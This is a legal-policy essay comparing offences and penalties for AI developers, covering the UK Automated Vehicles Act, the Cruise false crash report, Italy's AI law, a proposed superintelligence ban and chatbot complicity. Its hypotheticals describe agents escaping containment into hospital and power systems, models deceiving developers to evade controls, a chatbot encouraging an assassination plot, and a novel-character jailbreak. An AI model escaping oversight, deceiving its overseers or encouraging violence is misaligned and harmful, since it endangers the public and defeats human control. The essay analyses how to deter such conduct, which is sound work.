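Britain has written a detailed offence of this kind for self-driving vehicles. Under section 24 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company that is responsible for such vehicles, or applying to be, commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading information about their safety. Withholding required information is also a crime, and 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that this includes information in support of an application for authorisation. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, but the company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

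Section 25 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* raises the maximum to 14 years if someone dies or suffers a serious injury. Prosecutors must show that the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and that an incident of that kind then happened. Suppose a company hides tests in which its cars failed to recognise cyclists at night. If one of its cars kills a cyclist at night, the company could be guilty of the more serious offence, but not if the car kills someone by running a red light at noon. Prosecutors would not have to prove that an honest report would have led the regulator to take the cars off the road, which could be very difficult to show.

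The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also covers individuals, including the person a company nominates to answer for its information and senior managers who consented to or connived in the offence. The official text marks the information offences as "prospective", meaning ministers have not yet brought them into force.

The American case against the robotaxi company Cruise relied on an older, more general law. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to Local News Matters (2024), the car ran over her and stopped, but did not detect her underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise sent the required crash report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration but left out the dragging.

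The driverless car company Cruise was charged with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal agency's investigation (U.S. Department of Justice, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement in November 2024 and paid $500,000 (Claims Journal, 2024). Officials gave Cruise credit for investigating itself promptly and offering to cooperate (Courthouse News, *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*).

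The fine equalled the usual federal maximum for a company convicted of a felony, but it probably mattered less to Cruise than regulators' earlier actions. The road-safety agency had already imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty, and California had suspended the company's driverless-car permit within weeks of the crash.

The federal law requires intent, whereas the British offence also covers a company that carelessly sends an incomplete report. An AI developer could break the federal law by lying to an agency investigating an escaped AI agent. Staying silent usually wouldn't break it unless the developer, like Gree, had a legal duty to report.

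### Leaving out safeguards

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, instructs the government to create offences for failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems. The failure can be negligent and need not hurt anyone, but it must create a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to national security. The law gave the government a year to write the offences and set the penalties by decree. In the same law, Parliament itself created a much narrower crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, of harming a person by spreading deceptive AI-made images, video or audio of them without consent.

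A concrete danger is one that actually arose in the case before the court. Prosecutors might show, for example, that an escaped agent reached a hospital's network and could have shut it down. Drunk driving laws are stricter because they don't require a concrete danger, so a drunk driver is guilty even on an empty road.

The Italian law also requires the government to consider how much control a defendant actually had over the system. An executive who could have cancelled a test would therefore bear more responsibility than an engineer who wrote one part of the containment software. American courts ask a similar question under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, but they do not require negligence.

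Italian law calls a company's liability for its employees' crimes "administrative", although criminal courts decide it. The fine is usually capped at about €1.5 million. Unless the government set a different scale of fines, a large developer would have more to fear from the other orders courts can make in serious cases, such as a temporary ban on doing business.

An offence like Italy's would fit the attack on Hugging Face better than the American hacking law in one respect, because prosecutors would not have to show that OpenAI wanted its agents to enter anyone's computers. But they would have to show a danger to life, safety or national security, and the theft of private code may not pose one.

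Many American states already have a general endangerment offence. The Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver of the Uber test car, pleaded guilty to Arizona's version. A prosecutor could use such a law against a developer without waiting for an AI statute, but would have to prove that a particular person or the company was aware of the risk.

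France's endangerment offence is narrower. It punishes someone who deliberately breaks a specific safety duty set by statute or regulation and so exposes another person to an immediate risk of death or severe injury. This answers the objection about fair notice, because a developer would know in advance which rule it must follow. But there may be no rule yet for a new danger. Italy's version can cover dangers that regulators did not foresee, but a developer may learn only at its trial which safety measures the judge thinks it should have adopted.

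### Building a prohibited system

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Under the bill, a developer could commit a crime by building a prohibited system, even without lying to anyone or causing an accident. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms humans at most kinds of mental work or one that can devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader, including systems that merely matched human performance across a wide range of tasks.

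The bill would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Illinois liability bill. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the company would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public deployment. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violations could in some cases lead to up to 20 years in prison.

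The bill's broadest prohibition covers systems that are not yet superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" characteristics, even for internal use. They include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
- get round restrictions to hack into computers;
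- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Reason's main criticism is that this would outlaw the leading developers' existing models. The sponsors' own press release says that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI used in research and development. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and an executive who had read METR's estimate would struggle to claim they didn't know about the risk.

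The bill's list of precursors is not obviously limited to the most advanced developers. The sponsors could answer that the bill's purpose is to stop those developers, and Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems. As written, though, the list might cover much more. Ordinary chatbots can deceive people, and a university that had downloaded a model for research might "possess" a prohibited system. A characteristic also counts if it "could lead to" superintelligence, and scientists may dispute for years whether it could.

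Legislators could make the crime depend on an official notice. A regulator would test a model and, if the model had crossed a published threshold, notify the developer and order it to stop. Continuing after the order would be the offence. The developer would have fair warning, and jurors would not have to decide for themselves what counts as superintelligence. But a regulator might need months to test a model, and a secret project would never receive a notice, so the law would also have to require developers to register large training runs.

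Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. According to Reason, the existing bill uses that term only once and does not define it. A narrower ban would need a definition that distinguishes recursive self-improvement from developers' routine use of AI to write code.

The best argument for prohibiting a system in advance is Shavell's general argument for safety rules, that later penalties deter poorly when the harm is too large to compensate. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Cappelletti reports that the bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse in January 2027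 if it does not pass.

Other proposed bans depend on who benefits from the work rather than how dangerous the system is. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would prohibit Americans from advancing AI capabilities in China.

### Contributing to a user's crime

Florida's attorney general, who has been investigating OpenAI over the university shooting, has also been asking for a new law. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that it would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots "participate in criminal activity".

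The effect of such an offence would depend on how legislators defined participation in a user's crime. If prosecutors had to prove that someone at the company wanted the crime to happen, the offence would add little to accomplice liability. If any useful answer counted, a company could be liable because its chatbot had told a burglar when a shop closed. A workable version would have to require fault by the company, such as ignoring a warning about the user or leaving out a safeguard that its own tests had shown to be necessary.

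The GUARD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill about children and AI companions, defines fault more clearly. As introduced in October 2025, the bill would make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses a risk of drawing children into sexual conduct or encouraging suicide or violence. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted a child to come to harm. The maximum fine would be $100,000, which is far too small to deter a large developer by itself.

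Krook describes a British case that shows why accomplice law alone may not be enough. Jaswant Singh Chail told his companion on the chatbot app Replika that he intended to kill Queen Elizabeth II. "That's very wise," it replied, and it later assured him he could do it. Police caught him in royal grounds with a crossbow. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. A human friend who wrote those messages would probably have been guilty too, but a chatbot has no legal personality, and the judge did not consider whether its developer was responsible.

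Agents could make such gaps more common because they can hire people to do physical work. Krook calls these people "taskers" and points to RentAHuman, a website where AI agents advertise jobs such as taking a photograph or attending a meeting. In a crime that an agent organised, each tasker might see only a harmless errand, and the user might have asked for something legal. Krook proposes different offences for each group:

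- Users and taskers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge.
- People who knowingly bypassed an AI system's safeguards would commit an offence based on intent.
- Developers would answer for failures of corporate governance, and would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks.

Krook considers prosecuting the AI agent itself but rejects the idea as impractical.

Strict liability for taskers is the hardest of these proposals to defend. Suppose an AI agent pays a student $30 to collect a parcel, which turns out to contain stolen medicine. The student could be convicted for doing what any courier does. Limiting the offence to commonly known risks makes it less harsh, but if the student's fault is ignoring an obvious danger, prosecutors should have to prove negligence.

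An offence of bypassing safeguards is easier to justify, because the user has deliberately removed a protection. It would need an exception for researchers who bypass them to find weaknesses. Strict liability for developers would avoid disputes about what executives knew, but courts would also convict a company that took every reasonable precaution.

### Dissolving a company

In their early summary, Sanders and Casar proposed a "corporate death penalty" for companies that broke the ban on superintelligence. According to MeriTalk, this means cancelling a company's charter and permanently ending its business. Zephyr Teachout, the Fordham law professor, has argued for dissolving companies that break the law repeatedly. Boeing's history supports her case, since the company broke one agreement with prosecutors and then negotiated another.

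American states already have this power but rarely use it against large companies. In Delaware, where many of them are incorporated, the attorney general can ask a court to revoke a charter that a company has abused. In 2020 New York's attorney general tried to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a nonprofit gun-rights group, over alleged misuse of its money. In 2022 a judge threw out that part of the case but let the rest continue, ruling that the alleged misconduct had not caused the kind of public harm that would justify a "corporate death penalty".

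Dissolution would also do little to solve the judgment-proof problem. A company that expects a disaster to bankrupt it already stands to lose everything, so the threat of dissolution adds nothing. The threat is more useful against a profitable company that treats fines as a cost of doing business, but innocent employees would lose their jobs, as they did at Arthur Andersen.

A developer's models could survive its dissolution, since another company might buy them from the liquidator and hire the same engineers. Purdue's business passed to Knoa Pharma in a similar way, though under new owners and with new obligations. A judge who wanted to remove a dangerous model would have to order its deletion or put it under someone else's control, and could do either without closing the company. The Federal Trade Commission used a remedy of this kind in 2021, when it required Everalbum, which ran a photo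 storage app, to delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

### Penalties without a conviction

The main laws now governing advanced AI models rely on civil or administrative penalties:

| Law | Examples of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Making false statements about catastrophic risk, failing to report a critical incident, breaking the company's own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
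| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Failing to publish required safety information or report an incident, making false statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Breaking safety duties, giving regulators misleading information, refusing them access to a model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

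For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million. California's $1 million penalty would equal less than half an hour of that revenue. European regulators need to show only negligence and don't have to persuade a jury. This supports Khanna's point that a civil penalty can be as large as a criminal one, or much larger.

Managers cannot be sent to prison under any of the three laws. If an executive in California approved a false statement about a model's dangers, SB 53 would penalise only the company. To deter such executives, legislators could add an offence like Britain's to the existing duty and keep the civil penalty for careless mistakes.

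### Three test cases

Three invented cases show how much the designs differ.

In the first case, the open accident, a developer negligently skips a containment check before testing an agent. The agent escapes and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer tells the authorities everything that day.

In the concealed near miss, an agent escapes and enters a power company's control system, but leaves without changing anything. The head of testing tells nobody outside the company.

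In the user's crime, a man plans a murder with a chatbot's help. Nobody at the developer reads the conversation until after the killing.

The British row in the table imagines the same offence rewritten for AI developers.

| Design | Lowest fault required | Who could be charged | Longest prison term | Open accident | Concealed near miss | User's crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British information offence | None, but due diligence is a defence | Company, nominated individual, senior managers | 2 years, or 14 after a death or serious injury | No | Yes, if the law required a report | Only if the developer hid a relevant danger |
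| Italian safeguards offence | Negligence | Individuals; companies are liable separately | Left to the government | Yes | Yes, for the danger but not the silence | Perhaps, if a missing safeguard created the danger |
| Ban on superintelligence and its precursors | Recklessness | Individuals and companies | 20 years | Yes, if the agent had a banned trait | Yes, on the same condition | Only if the chatbot had a banned trait |
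| Florida's proposal | Depends on how the law defines participation | Companies | None among the penalties reported | No | No | Possibly |

An information offence is not enough on its own because it would not cover the open accident, in which a patient died and the developer was careless but hid nothing. Only the Italian design punishes the skipped check itself. If the developer had made every reasonable check and the agent had still escaped, the developer would be innocent under the Italian design, but the superintelligence ban could still apply because the agent was able to hack into computers.

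In the case of the concealed near miss, liability depends on which incidents the law requires a company to report. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a developer must also report some cases in which a model deceives the developer to evade its controls. A developer in California would therefore often not have to report an agent that entered a power company's system and did no damage. Making failure to report a crime would not help unless legislators also widened the definition of a critical incident to include near misses. They might then have to protect staff who reported honestly, or developers would have a reason not to look for such incidents.

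Under the British design, a developer could be prosecuted over some users' crimes without proof that it wanted them to happen. Suppose the developer's tests had shown that its chatbot helped people plan murders if they described the victim as a character in a novel, and the company left those results out of a required report. If the man then used that trick, the company could face the heavier offence, because the missing results concerned the kind of harm that followed. Prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone had read his messages. If the developer had reported the weakness and released the chatbot anyway, prosecutors would need a safeguards offence or a manslaughter charge instead.
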